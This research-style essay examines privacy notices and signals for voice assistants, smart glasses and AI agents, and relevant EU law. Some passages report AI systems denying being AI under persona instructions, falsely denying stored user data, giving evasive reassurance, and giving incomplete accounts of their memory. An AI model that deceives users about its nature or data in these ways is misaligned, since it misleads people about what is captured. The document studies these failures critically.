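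However, the usual announcement that a call "may be recorded for training purposes" is weak. If the company plays it on every call but records only one in ten, callers can't tell whether theirs is being recorded. "Training" could mean coaching staff or training an AI model. Callers who object can often only hang up, which is a poor option for someone whose bank card has just gone missing. The recording also includes the announcement, and only the company has a copy.

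A chime is quicker than a sentence and works in any language, and a device can repeat it for people who arrive late. But people have to know what it means. Most people who saw the red camera symbol in the webcam experiments did not report a recording. Most people in a room could likewise mistake a chime for somebody's phone. A shutter sound is easier to recognise, although it suggests a single photo rather than an hour of video.

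People can also hear an announcement without registering it. Those who often phone companies have heard the same recording announcement many times and have probably become used to it. A researcher could test this by asking callers, a few minutes into a call, whether the company was recording them, and comparing their answers with those of callers who had heard no announcement. The webcam experiments and the studies of Alexa's notices can't show whether callers register the announcement. Sabir and colleagues played a tone before every version of their spoken notice, so their results don't show whether the tone helped.

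The kitchen assistant could play a tone to attract attention, then explain in a short sentence what was happening. The light ring would have to show that the camera was on to guests who arrived after the announcement, and to those who had heard it and wanted to know whether the camera was still on.

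## Whether an assistant can explain its own data practices

A dinner guest could ask a kitchen assistant whether its owner can replay recordings of the evening. In experiments, people who could question a chatbot about a consent form or privacy policy understood the document better than people who had only the text. Those chatbots had a document to explain, but an assistant has much less information to draw on when it describes its own storage and memory. In a 2026 audit of five assistants, asking "What do you remember about me?" produced little more than half as many details as asking about each detail separately.

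The maker has to write a spoken announcement in advance, and everyone hears the same twenty words. In a conversation, people can ask about what matters to them. The guest can ask whether anyone can replay a recording of the evening, the owner can ask whether the maker trains its models on the calendar, and either can follow up if the answer is unclear. They also have a reason to listen, because they get the answer when they want it. However, people have to know what to ask, and someone who thinks Amazon makes every Alexa skill won't ask which company made a particular one.

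### Chatbots that explain a document

In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested Rumi, a chatbot that took people through the consent form for a survey about problematic social media use. Half of the 238 American participants read the form on a web page, while the other half got the same text from Rumi one section at a time and could type questions at any point. The researchers prepared answers to more than 200 likely questions and checked each one by hand, because a chatbot that wrote its own answers might have invented some.

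Rumi's users got 61 percent of the comprehension questions right, compared with 46 percent for those who read the form. The questions were practical, such as how to protect their privacy after a data breach. Rumi's users spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the form, while the others spent 1.24 minutes. Because the experiment compared the two methods as wholes, it can't show whether Rumi's answers improved comprehension or people understood more because Rumi slowed them down. Users asked Rumi 449 questions, nearly four each, and it answered 389 of them. About one in six questions concerned the risks of taking part.

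Both groups still missed a lot. The researchers had planted two odd statements in the form, one about an orange cat and one about a blue background, and only 26 of the 238 people remembered both colours.

Rumi's users also trusted the researchers more (5.60 out of 7, against 4.92) and gave more detailed and relevant answers in the survey that followed. In the researchers' analysis, a more equal relationship with the research team explained part of that improvement, but better understanding of the form did not reliably explain any of it. A company might therefore get more data from its customers by giving them a friendly consent chatbot, even if they learn little from it.

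*Polisis* (2018) describes PriBot, a chatbot that answered questions about privacy policies. It sorted a policy's passages and the user's question by subject, then returned the passages that matched best. The researchers tested it on 120 questions that people had asked companies on Twitter. The first passage correctly answered 68 percent of the questions, and at least one of the first three correctly answered 82 percent.

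In the same study, 700 people judged whether the passages answered the questions. For comparison, some of them saw passages picked at random. The first random passage was correct for only 8 percent of questions, but raters judged it relevant for 37 percent. Some probably accepted a passage because it was on roughly the right topic. So users are unlikely to catch many of a chatbot's mistakes.

Large language models write an answer in their own words instead of returning a passage. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, built a chatbot that points out the important parts of a policy, which helps people who don't know what to ask, and then takes questions. In a study of 100 people, those with the chatbot scored 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension and took 5.5 minutes, while those who read the policy scored 1.8 and took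 15.8 minutes. The chatbot saved time even though Rumi took people longer, probably because people who expect a quiz read a policy more carefully than people who want to get on with a survey. Outside a study, most people would not have read the policy at all.

In a separate test on policies that law students had annotated, the model behind this chatbot found only 16 percent of the passages about how long a company keeps data, though its labels were nearly always right when it did apply them. An owner who relied on such a chatbot to pick out the important points might never hear how long their data is kept, and nothing in the conversation would reveal the omission. The model was small and dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

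When Sun and colleagues tested the same model on questions about privacy policies, it also tended to invent answers, even under strict controls on its output. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, gave 22 people a browser extension that summarised privacy policies and answered questions about them. The extension made them more aware of privacy, but they had difficulty trusting it.

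### How explanations change people's worries

An explanation can also change how people feel about a device without making them better informed. In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) gave 1,290 voice assistant owners in the United Kingdom a written description of an invented assistant. Every description covered the basics of how the assistant worked, and some added information about privacy, security, reliability or any combination of these. The owners then rated their concerns on seven-point scales.

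Seymour and Such conclude that privacy information eased privacy concerns, while information about reliability, such as the assistant mishearing a request, made people trust the assistant less. People who read only the extra privacy information rated a privacy breach 0.66 points less likely than people who read only about reliability. The privacy information was not very reassuring, though, since one version said that the maker stored recordings on its servers and used them to improve its software.

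The first half of their conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Privacy information lowered concern only compared with descriptions that mentioned reliability or security problems. The researchers report no significant difference between privacy information and the basic description alone. The privacy information may have had little effect, and reading about the problems may have caused the worry.

Participants also explained the assistant in their own words, and very few made incorrect statements. None mentioned lookalike skills, although a sixth had read about the risk. An assistant could mention a risk like this and still leave the listener unaware of it.

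### What a model can know about its maker

Rumi and PriBot had a text to work from, while the language model in a kitchen assistant works from the conversation and whatever its maker adds to it. The model can't observe the servers that hold the recordings, the contracts for sharing them or the staff who review them. If the owner asks how long the maker keeps recordings, the answer may come from the model's training text, which goes out of date, or from the maker's instructions, which include only what the maker chose to put in. The software could also look up the current policy and the owner's settings before answering.

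An assistant's data practices can change quickly and differ between users of the same product. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, Anthropic's terms from September 2025 set a retention period of 30 days for consumers who opted out of training and five years for those who didn't. A model trained that summer would have learned the old terms, and even one that knew the new terms would have needed to check the user's settings. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations even if users deleted them. A model that relied on older text would have told users that their deleted chats were gone.

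A model that lacks the relevant facts can give reassurance instead of an answer. *Privacy Preserving Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT whether it could unlearn the text of their chat, and then asked for an accurate answer. ChatGPT kept replying that it was designed to respect privacy and that OpenAI had strict security measures, which did not answer the question.

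### Asking an assistant what it remembers

Many assistants now have long-term memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI tells users on a help page, reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), that they are in control and can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how complete an assistant's account of its memory is. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal details, and had them chat with five assistants about everyday tasks. The details came up naturally, without any request to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the long-term memory. They looked for each detail on the page where users can view their memories, asked the assistants "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each detail separately.

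| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details from the general question | Details from specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Average | 21% | 23% | 42% |

Owners would naturally ask the general question, and makers suggest it in their own documents. Claude's answers to it contained 5 of the 83 details, while its answers to specific questions contained 21. A participant in a study of disabled people's use of AI, described below, regularly asks assistants what they know, finds the answers "90% right" and corrects the rest. This can catch mistakes in an answer but not omissions.

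Even a specific question can get a false answer. Copilot denied having a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a differently worded request. The denial may have come from a safeguard for sensitive details. Such safeguards make sense in a kitchen, where guests could hear an assistant recite what it holds about the owner. But an assistant can refuse to read out a detail without denying that it has it.

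The researchers also deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked the specific questions again. ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 26.7 percent of its answers, Copilot in 23.8 percent, Replika in 13.4 percent, Claude in 0.6 percent and Gemini in none, although Gemini revealed a few details in response to trickier prompts. The companies warn that deletion takes time to spread through their systems, so some of the data may have disappeared later. The test used free accounts and only two invented people, but many of the details were deliberately unusual, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain most of the results.

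Deleting a message may not remove the fact it contained. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user whose location could still be worked out from two later messages after the two that stated it were deleted. If the owner tells the kitchen assistant to forget where they are going on holiday, it could truthfully reply that it has deleted the message, even though a question about sun cream and a currency conversion still reveal the destination.

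### Saying that it is an AI

Assistants are better at disclosing that they are AI systems, which laws in the European Union and California require in some circumstances. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should always say it is an AI when asked directly, because a company that builds a product on the model can leave out an on-screen label. They tested six models in text and two of them in voice. They asked each model in 20 different ways whether it was an AI or a human, under 35 sets of instructions.

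When told only to be a helpful assistant, most of the text models said they were AI nearly every time, though one from the voice company Hume did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below half for most of them. When the instructions also told the model never to say it was an AI, the rate fell below 1.5 percent for all of them. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" raised the rate, but it stayed below 25 percent. The test covered single questions in English, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

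The study included no questions about data, and a model that passed its test could still be wrong about what data its developer keeps. Developers can train a model to say it is an AI because that is true in every product and for every user, but retention periods vary between products. If a developer trained a model to say that recordings are deleted after 30 days, the answer would be false in another company's product that kept them for a year.

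People may also be less careful when they know they are talking to an AI. In the earlier experiment, people were more willing to give health information to an automated character than to one with a human operator. If one sentence of instructions can make a model deny being an AI, a company could probably also steer the model's answers about data.

### Controls over memory in conversation

An assistant could ask, each time someone tells it something, whether to remember it. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled Americans who used assistants such as ChatGPT and often had to mention a disability to get useful help. Eight of them discussed a similar idea, a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it, and four of those eight declined it.

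The four gave different reasons. One said that nobody can know in advance when a fact will be relevant. Another would never use the control because "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory". A third was happy with things as they were, and the fourth did not want assistants to remember them at all. Of the other four, one found such options helpful, one thought better training might be the answer, and two preferred other versions, such as a time limit on a memory.

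All five people who discussed being able to see what an assistant stores, or where the information in an answer comes from, liked the idea. One wanted the assistant to say when it was using something they had told it earlier, and why. People would see such a notice when the old information affects a new answer, and would not have to decide anything in advance. But the interviewer suggested most of these designs herself, and 12 interviews are too few to estimate how many people would reject a control, though they can show why some might.

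The interviews also suggest that people think of both the assistant and the company behind it as recipients of what they say. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mostly because it doesn't judge them. Three told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted because they were thinking of the company that stores the data. One of the 12 participants learned during the interview that assistants have memories. A chatty assistant keeps people's attention on itself rather than the company, so an explanation of its data practices should name the company that receives the data.

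### When a firm's assistant describes the firm

A company has a stake in how its assistant answers questions about data. Seymour and Such point out that several large makers of voice assistants also lead in advertising and online shopping, so their profits can conflict with their customers' privacy. A false answer would be risky for the company, because a customer could save it and show it to a regulator. Vague or incomplete answers are safer for the company and harder to spot, since users can't see the assistant's instructions.

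One remedy is to make the assistant answer from the policy and show the passage it used, as PriBot did, so that users can compare the answer with the company's own words. *Polisis* also suggests telling users when no passage matches their question well, because the policy may not contain an answer. The exact words matter because a company can be held to its policy. The same paper recommends a disclaimer that automated answers do not represent the company, so a customer who relied on an incorrect paraphrase might have no claim.

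Another remedy is for someone other than the maker to run the chatbot. A consumer group, for example, would have no interest in making the maker look good, and its chatbot could read the kitchen assistant's policy. But the chatbot could not see the owner's settings, and a company could word its policy to mislead it.

Neither remedy helps if the company's own text is wrong. OpenAI's help page stated in January 2026 that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked it to. When Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT in June and July, it kept 91 percent of the health details and all the sensitive events that came up in ordinary conversation. ChatGPT may have changed in between, or the page may have described only one kind of memory. Otherwise, an assistant that quoted the page word for word would have misled the people who asked.

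## What cues can show about AI agents that act for a user

A camera light shows when a camera is on, but an AI agent takes in most of its data through accounts and screens, which have no such light. Makers have therefore given agents other displays, such as activity logs and requests for approval. These mostly show what an agent does, for example that it is about to send an email or buy a ticket. They show much less about what it has read, what it keeps and who gets the data next. People who write to the agent's user usually see none of these displays.

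### What an agent takes in

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents, launched in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statements that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that it "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the connected apps. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. To find something like that, a dot probably has to read many messages unrelated to invoices.

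Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that OpenAI limits this background work to read-only tools. A dot can't delete or send anything during this research, though it may still act alone on tasks where its user has allowed that. The limit doesn't reduce data capture, because an agent captures data by reading.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf. Users decide which apps it connects to and whether it can send email or only read it. SiliconANGLE notes that Muse asks for far more information than Facebook and Instagram can see. Muse also remembers details that people mention once. In Meta's example, it suggests a menu for a dinner party and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. A host who tells the agent about a guest's dietary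 restriction can reveal that guest's illness or religion.

Other agents work on the user's own screen. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can operate a person's regular Chrome browser, including sites where they are already signed in. Two OpenAI features for Macs also record what the user does, to give the assistant more context. Chronicle takes screenshots at intervals, sends them to OpenAI's servers and stores text summaries unencrypted on the user's computer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. Computer History records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*. A keystroke record could include a message that someone typed but decided not to send.

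An AI system can start collecting data as soon as a user connects an account. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by Digital Applied (2026), when someone connects Gmail, Calendar or Drive, ChatGPT may create an indexed copy and keep it in sync. If memory is on, ChatGPT can use that copy to personalise answers unrelated to email.

An agent also produces new data. ChatGPT's memory was a list of facts that the user could manage until an update in mid-2026 replaced it with a profile that the software writes from past chats. Caswell, in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, points out that part of the profile is inference, and that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not show all of it. A wrong guess is harder for users to find than a wrong fact they typed themselves, and it can affect every later answer.

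### Booking a trip from an inbox

Suppose the owner of the kitchen assistant asks it to book the weekend in Lisbon that Marta, the friend who comes to dinner, suggested. Marta's email gave two possible dates, her name as it appears in her passport, and a request for a hotel with a lift, because she is recovering from knee surgery. The table traces the booking, assuming the assistant works much like the products above.

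| Step | What the assistant captures or passes on | Whose data it is | Cue that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner connects the inbox, months earlier | Possibly a synced copy of all the mail | The owner's and every correspondent's | Permission screen at set-up |
| 2. The assistant looks for Marta's email | Her dates, passport name and surgery, and other messages that match the search | Marta's and other senders' | Log entry that lists the messages, or a spoken "searching your email" |
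| 3. It checks the calendar | The free weekend and the appointments around it | The owner's and that of people they meet | Log entry |
| 4. It compares flights in a browser | Pages visited, perhaps with screenshots | The owner's | Live view of the screen, moving cursor |
| 5. It sends the booking to a travel company's agent | Both names, the dates and the need for a lift | The owner's and Marta's | Preview of the exact message |
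| 6. The travel company's agent contacts a hotel's agent | The same details, perhaps with others | The owner's and Marta's | A notice from the travel company, or a line in the preview at step 5 |
| 7. The assistant pays | Price and card details | The owner's | Request for approval |
| 8. It stores what it has learned | Travel habits, Marta's knee, perhaps a guess that the two are a couple | The owner's and Marta's | Memory page, or a notice whenever it saves something |

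Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can go ahead with lower-risk tasks its user has already authorised. An assistant with the same rule would ask the owner at steps 5 and 7, after it had read about Marta's surgery, so the requests could only affect what happened to the information next.

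How much the owner learns at step 5 depends on the wording. "Send Marta's details to the travel company?" doesn't show that the message mentions an operation. If the preview shows the full text, the owner can delete the mention of the operation and keep the request for a lift, which is all the hotel needs.

The assistant cannot see step 6. Its log can accurately show that it passed two names to a travel company, but only the company knows where they went afterwards. Agents already depend on outside firms in less obvious places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that a messaging company called Linq carries the text messages people exchange with their dot. To the user, this presumably looks like a conversation with one party.

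Meta has done the most to reduce the data involved at the payment step. Muse can pay with a one-time card number from the payment service Link, which hides the real card details, and it can use stored passwords without seeing them. If an agent never receives the real card number, it doesn't need a cue to disclose that it collected it.

### Live views, logs and previews

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI sold before Dots and has since retired, had an unusually full set of displays. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, it showed its reasoning and a trace of everything it did, and asked for the user's input at steps such as a checkout. Its "watch mode" required the user to supervise sensitive tasks, and users could pause or stop the agent at any time.

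Live views of an agent's work help only while somebody is watching, and newer agents do much of their work unwatched. OpenAI's Codex can operate any app on a Mac with its own cursor, and The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* reports that several agents can do this at once without disturbing the user. Muse keeps working after people close the app. A moving cursor also shows only where an agent clicks, and an agent can read a whole page without clicking anything. An agent that reads mail through a connected app may not open a window at all.

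Owners can read a log the next morning, so they don't have to watch the agent work. Meta promises "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". OpenAI's most expensive model can split a job among several agents, and users can open each finished task to see what that agent did. It is hard to choose the right level of detail. If the search for Marta's email opens 60 messages, the entry "searched email" is quick to read but leaves out the number. A list of all 60 is complete, but few owners would read to the end. A more useful entry would be "Opened 60 messages from 23 people and sent details from one of them to the travel company", with a link to the full list.

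What produces the log also matters. If the language model writes it, the log could have the same gaps as an assistant's spoken account of what it remembers. Muse's design would allow a more reliable log. A second program, the Sentinel, runs on the same cloud computer but separately from Muse, and it must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. If the Sentinel logged every request, the log would resemble an interlock on a camera, because Muse could not send data without leaving an entry. Muse presumably has to fetch mail over the internet too, so the Sentinel could also record what Muse reads. Meta doesn't specify whether the audit trail works this way.

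Previews and permission requests are better timed than logs because the user can still refuse. But users approve nearly all of them, and companies have responded by letting software decide more often. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes safeguards that include rules users set for their dot and a separate check before it acts. The drawback, as with Claude Code's automated check, is that users hear less about what the agent does.

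OpenAI presents its dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that people can name (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). To work as an indicator, like a face that closes its eyes when the camera is off, the character would have to change with what the dot was doing, for example by holding up an envelope while it had mail open. ChatGPT's voice mode already does something similar with short spoken phrases that let people know when it is searching.

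Most accounts of these displays come from the companies that built them, and they establish only that the displays exist. Almost no research has tested whether people learn from them what an agent has seen or sent. The experiments on permission requests counted what people approved or blocked. In Yan's experiment, people felt very much in control even though the simulated assistant often read private messages unnecessarily, so feeling in control is poor evidence that people know what an agent has seen or sent. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we're opting into* says consumers don't seem to understand what they give up with features such as Computer History. That may well be right, but it is a journalist's impression, not a measurement.

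A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people to supervise an agent while it booked the Lisbon trip. Some would have a live view, some a log, and some only the requests for approval. Afterwards everyone would answer the same questions about which messages the agent opened, what the travel company received, and what the agent still held. The researchers could check the answers against the agent's record. The test is worth running because nearly everybody in the webcam study noticed the red symbol, yet most still did not report that the camera was recording.

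### Correspondents and people in meetings

Marta emailed a friend, and a company's software read the email without her consent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* argues that people who use an agent on their mail and calendar should ask what happens to their family's and employer's data as well as their own.

People who write to many others are the most exposed. Suppose one person in ten has connected their inbox to an agent. If Marta emails ten friends, the chance that at least one agent can read her message is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that her friends chose independently. Friends tend to adopt the same products, which would lower the chance for some senders and raise it for others.

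A cue that would reach Marta in time is hard to design. The assistant could add a line to the owner's replies saying that software reads the inbox, but she would see it only after sending her first email. She could see a mark beside the owner's address before sending anything, but mail companies would then have to publish who uses an agent, which is itself personal information.

Restricting the agent looks more promising than informing the correspondent. The kitchen assistant could open only the conversation it needs and store nothing about other people's health. Ordinary access rules would not achieve this. One proposal in a report on a privacy hackathon (OpenAI, 2026) would let agents retrieve only the data their users have permission to see. That is sensible inside a company, where an agent might otherwise open a colleague's files, but it would not help Marta, because the owner has every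 right to read her email.

Meetings are a little easier, because everyone is present and somebody can speak up. OpenAI's Meetings plugin, released as a test version in September 2026, runs on one participant's Mac. It takes notes and saves a summary with action items, which the participant can keep private or share with a team. OpenAI deletes the audio once the notes are ready, and nobody can replay it.

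Deleting the recording removes some dangers, such as someone later posting a clip of a participant losing their temper. But the notes remain, and ChatGPT can use them to update a project plan or draft a follow-up message. Participants also have no recording to check if they dispute the summary, for example because it attributes a promise to the wrong person.

A light that showed when the microphone was on would correctly turn on for the meeting and off at the end, but it would not show that a written account of the meeting now existed, or in whose files. The person using the note-taker could explain this at the start: "I'm using ChatGPT to take notes; it deletes the audio, and I'll send you all the summary." This relies on that person to speak up, as smart glasses rely on their wearers, and people who join late will miss it. An AI note-taker that appeared in the list of participants for the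 whole call would be visible to latecomers too, but a meeting in a room with no shared screen may have no such list.

### The people behind the machine

Other people sometimes see what an agent or a device has captured. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, screenshots and browsing history from that agent, which has since been retired, were kept until the user deleted them, and authorised staff and service providers might view them. A live view would not show the user when this happened.

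In the best-known case, a Swedish investigation reported in 2026 that contractors in Nairobi were viewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. As with Ring's doorbells, a working recording light could not have warned anyone of this, because the contractors saw the footage afterwards, in another country.

Companies usually disclose human review with a phrase such as "staff may review some recordings". How much that matters to a person depends on how many recordings they appear in. If staff watch one clip in every thousand and a household's devices upload 20 clips a day, staff would watch about seven of that household's clips a year on average.

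| Share of clips that staff watch | Chance for one clip | Chance that staff watch at least one of a household's 7,300 clips in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 52% |

These rates are invented, and real reviewers may not choose clips at random. Still, the same words would describe a remote possibility to a guest who appears in one clip and a near certainty to the family that lives there. A maker could do better by telling people afterwards, for example with an entry in the kitchen assistant's log such as "A reviewer watched 40 seconds of video from 3 March". That would come too late to prevent the viewing, but the owner could then turn the setting off. The guest would find out only if the owner told them.

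Some home robots let a remote operator see through their cameras and steer them. The operator sees the room live, so a cue can appear while someone is watching. An ordinary camera light is on whether a person or only software is using the camera, so the robot needs a second signal to show that a person is present. A spoken notice such as "A person at the company is now watching through this camera" takes about four seconds, and a light of a different colour could stay on while the operator is connected.

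The difference matters because people may tell a machine things they would keep from a human operator. A robot whose body and face stay the same when an operator takes over encourages that openness while a person is watching. The operator's connection should also wait for the household's agreement, because a signal that starts with the video gives people no time to get dressed. Neither light would show whether the company stores what the operator saw.

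### Honest signals and what happens next

These cases support an argument against relying on signals that a system is capturing data, even accurate ones. The better such a signal works, the more people may trust it about things it wasn't meant to show. When a light goes out, they might conclude that nothing more will happen to their data, when storage, review and sharing may only be starting.

A signal can leave out much of what a device collects. The light on Meta's glasses, for example, does not indicate that Meta collects "Product Data" or how long it keeps it. In a disclosure for the glasses' app, Meta (2025) states that it collects this data continually while the glasses are connected. The data comes from the sensors and the operating system, and covers how the glasses perform, how people use them and what surroundings they are in. It need not include pictures, and the amount depends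 on use. Meta keeps the data for as long as it needs it to provide its products, among other purposes.

Software cues can also mislead people about what a company keeps. A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the list at once, but Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reported in June that deleting a chat did not erase the memories ChatGPT had derived from it. By November, according to Rojas's *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (2026), OpenAI stated on its help pages that the memory summary could survive for another 30 days. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October, hide a conversation behind a PIN but do not change the settings for retention and training, so the lock protects the conversation from a curious housemate but not from the company.

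Defenders of indicators reply that one signal doesn't have to convey everything. In a layered notice, a cue marks the moment of capture, a short statement gives the main facts about later use, and a full policy covers the rest. The light ring would get the guest's attention, the assistant would answer a question about storage, and the maker's website would have the details.

The reply is right in principle, but people drop out at each layer. Suppose that 40 of 100 guests notice the ring and know that the camera is running, eight of those ask what it means and hear what happens to the video, and four of those eight go on to read about it. The other 32 who noticed the ring have only that signal, which is supposed to be misleading on its own.

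People also have to be able to find the deeper layers. OpenAI's help index for *ChatGPT* has separate articles on the privacy of dots, the data from connected Google accounts, the permissions of connected apps, the cloud browser and the wallet for purchases. Somebody whose dot booked the Lisbon trip from a Gmail inbox might need all five. In September OpenAI began offering a Privacy Center inside ChatGPT that gathers some of this information.

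Layered notices link collection to later use most reliably when the first layer already states the most important fact about that use. The maker of the kitchen assistant could print "Staff may watch recordings" beside the light ring, where anyone looking at the ring would see it. A printed label can't change when the policy does, but it suits a practice that stays the same. For the trip, the preview at step 5 could end with "The travel company will pass this to the hotel", which the owner would read while they could still remove the mention of surgery. Two entries in OpenAI's hackathon report apply the same idea to people's own forms and posts. One would analyse a form as someone fills it in and tell them what they are disclosing, and the other would warn people what others might infer from a post before they publish it. Both were proposals, with no evidence yet that the warnings would work.

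A company can also change how it handles data after collection so that a simple signal describes it correctly. Meta announced in September that it would introduce a version of Muse later in the year that encrypts the agent's whole cloud computer, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not open it. A closed padlock on that product would correctly indicate that Meta's staff cannot read what is stored there. This is close to Calo's suggestion that a pair of eyes should vanish when a person encrypts their data. The padlock would cover only what stays on that computer, and the travel company and the hotel would still receive Marta's name in readable form.

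## What the law requires of a notice or signal

Few laws require a light, sound or display, so makers chose to include most of those described so far. European privacy law requires companies to give people far more information than a light can convey, though it accepts signs, sounds and icons as part of a notice. In the United States, companies mainly have to avoid misleading people, and some states also require notice before a recording or when a business collects data. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill requiring recording indicators on wearable devices, but the governor vetoed it.

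### European data protection law

Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers data that a company collects directly from a person. When it collects the data, the company has to tell the person who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long the company will keep it, and what rights the person has. Article 12 requires this information to be easy to find and in clear and plain language. Companies may use standard icons "in combination with" the information, so a light or camera symbol can't replace it. Article 12 also lets the European Commission draw up a standard set of icons, but the Commission had not done so by 2025.

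Article 14 covers data that a company gets from someone else, such as Marta's email in her friend's inbox. The company has up to a month to inform her, or less if it contacts her or passes on the data sooner. It doesn't have to inform her if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect her interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The maker of an AI agent would probably rely on this exception, because otherwise it would have to write to everyone who had ever emailed a customer. The information would then be in a written policy that Marta has no reason to look for.

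The GDPR doesn't apply to people acting purely in their private or household lives, so the owner who connects the inbox probably has no duty to tell her either. The exemption doesn't cover the maker, and it has limits for individuals too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that it doesn't cover a home security camera that films the public street.

The same court ruled in December 2025 on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport. It held that Article 13 required the operator to inform passengers at the time of filming, because a later notice would allow hidden surveillance. The court accepted a layered notice, with the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. A recording light could draw attention to this notice but could not replace it.

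The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied these duties to voice assistants in guidelines from 2021. Makers have to inform the registered owner, other users and anyone the device records by accident. They should also make clear whether the device is only waiting for its wake word or is sending sound to a server. Lights and sounds can do this, provided people with disabilities can perceive them too. An assistant that shares an account with services such as email should have a clearly separate section in the privacy policy.

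The kitchen assistant's maker could therefore meet part of its duty to a dinner guest with a light ring and a short spoken notice. The guest would still need an easy way to reach the rest of the information, such as a printed code on the device that links to the full notice.

### Regulators and the light on Meta's glasses

Regulators questioned the light on Meta's first camera glasses within days of their launch in September 2021. Italy's data protection authority raised the matter with its Irish counterpart, which supervises the company in the EU. The two authorities pointed out that people can usually see a phone when somebody films with it, whereas the glasses had only a very small light. They had seen no proof of comprehensive field testing to show that the light gave effective notice. They asked the company, then called Facebook, to demonstrate that the light was effective and to run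 a campaign to inform the public.

The regulators did not stop sales, but they had asked for evidence that bystanders learned they were being filmed. The next generation of glasses has a larger light, which may be easier to see, but that is not the evidence they requested.

Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, reports that Hamburg's data protection authority tested Meta's smart glasses and found the recording light hard to recognise. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* adds that the problem was worst outdoors and in direct sunlight. According to Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train AI*, a study by the campaign group HateAid found that 61 percent of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal.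 HateAid has an interest in this result because it wants the glasses off the German market. Recognising a light in a survey is also different from spotting one in the street.

In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board published a statement on smart glasses. Soares reports that the statement isn't binding, but that the board thinks makers and service providers can't shift their legal duties onto wearers. Makers of home cameras commonly tell customers to inform their own visitors, and the board's view counts against that practice.

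Germany also has a stricter law, which bans devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for filming people unnoticed. In *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED*, Knake (2026) explains that the ban depends on whether the person affected can clearly recognise the recording function during normal use. The Federal Network Agency, which enforces the law, accepted the light as a sufficient signal and saw no grounds for a ban. It also told Knake that it had not physically inspected the second-generation glasses named in HateAid's criminal complaint. When Knake asked about the AI features that use the camera while the light stays off, the agency said it could not currently give an assessment. If it concluded that those features count as recording, it could no longer rely on the light alone to justify its decision.

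### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act covers what people should know about an AI system, but deals only briefly with the data it collects. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses a system to recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric features must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The information must be clear, and people must get it by their first interaction or exposure. A label or a spoken sentence could satisfy either duty.

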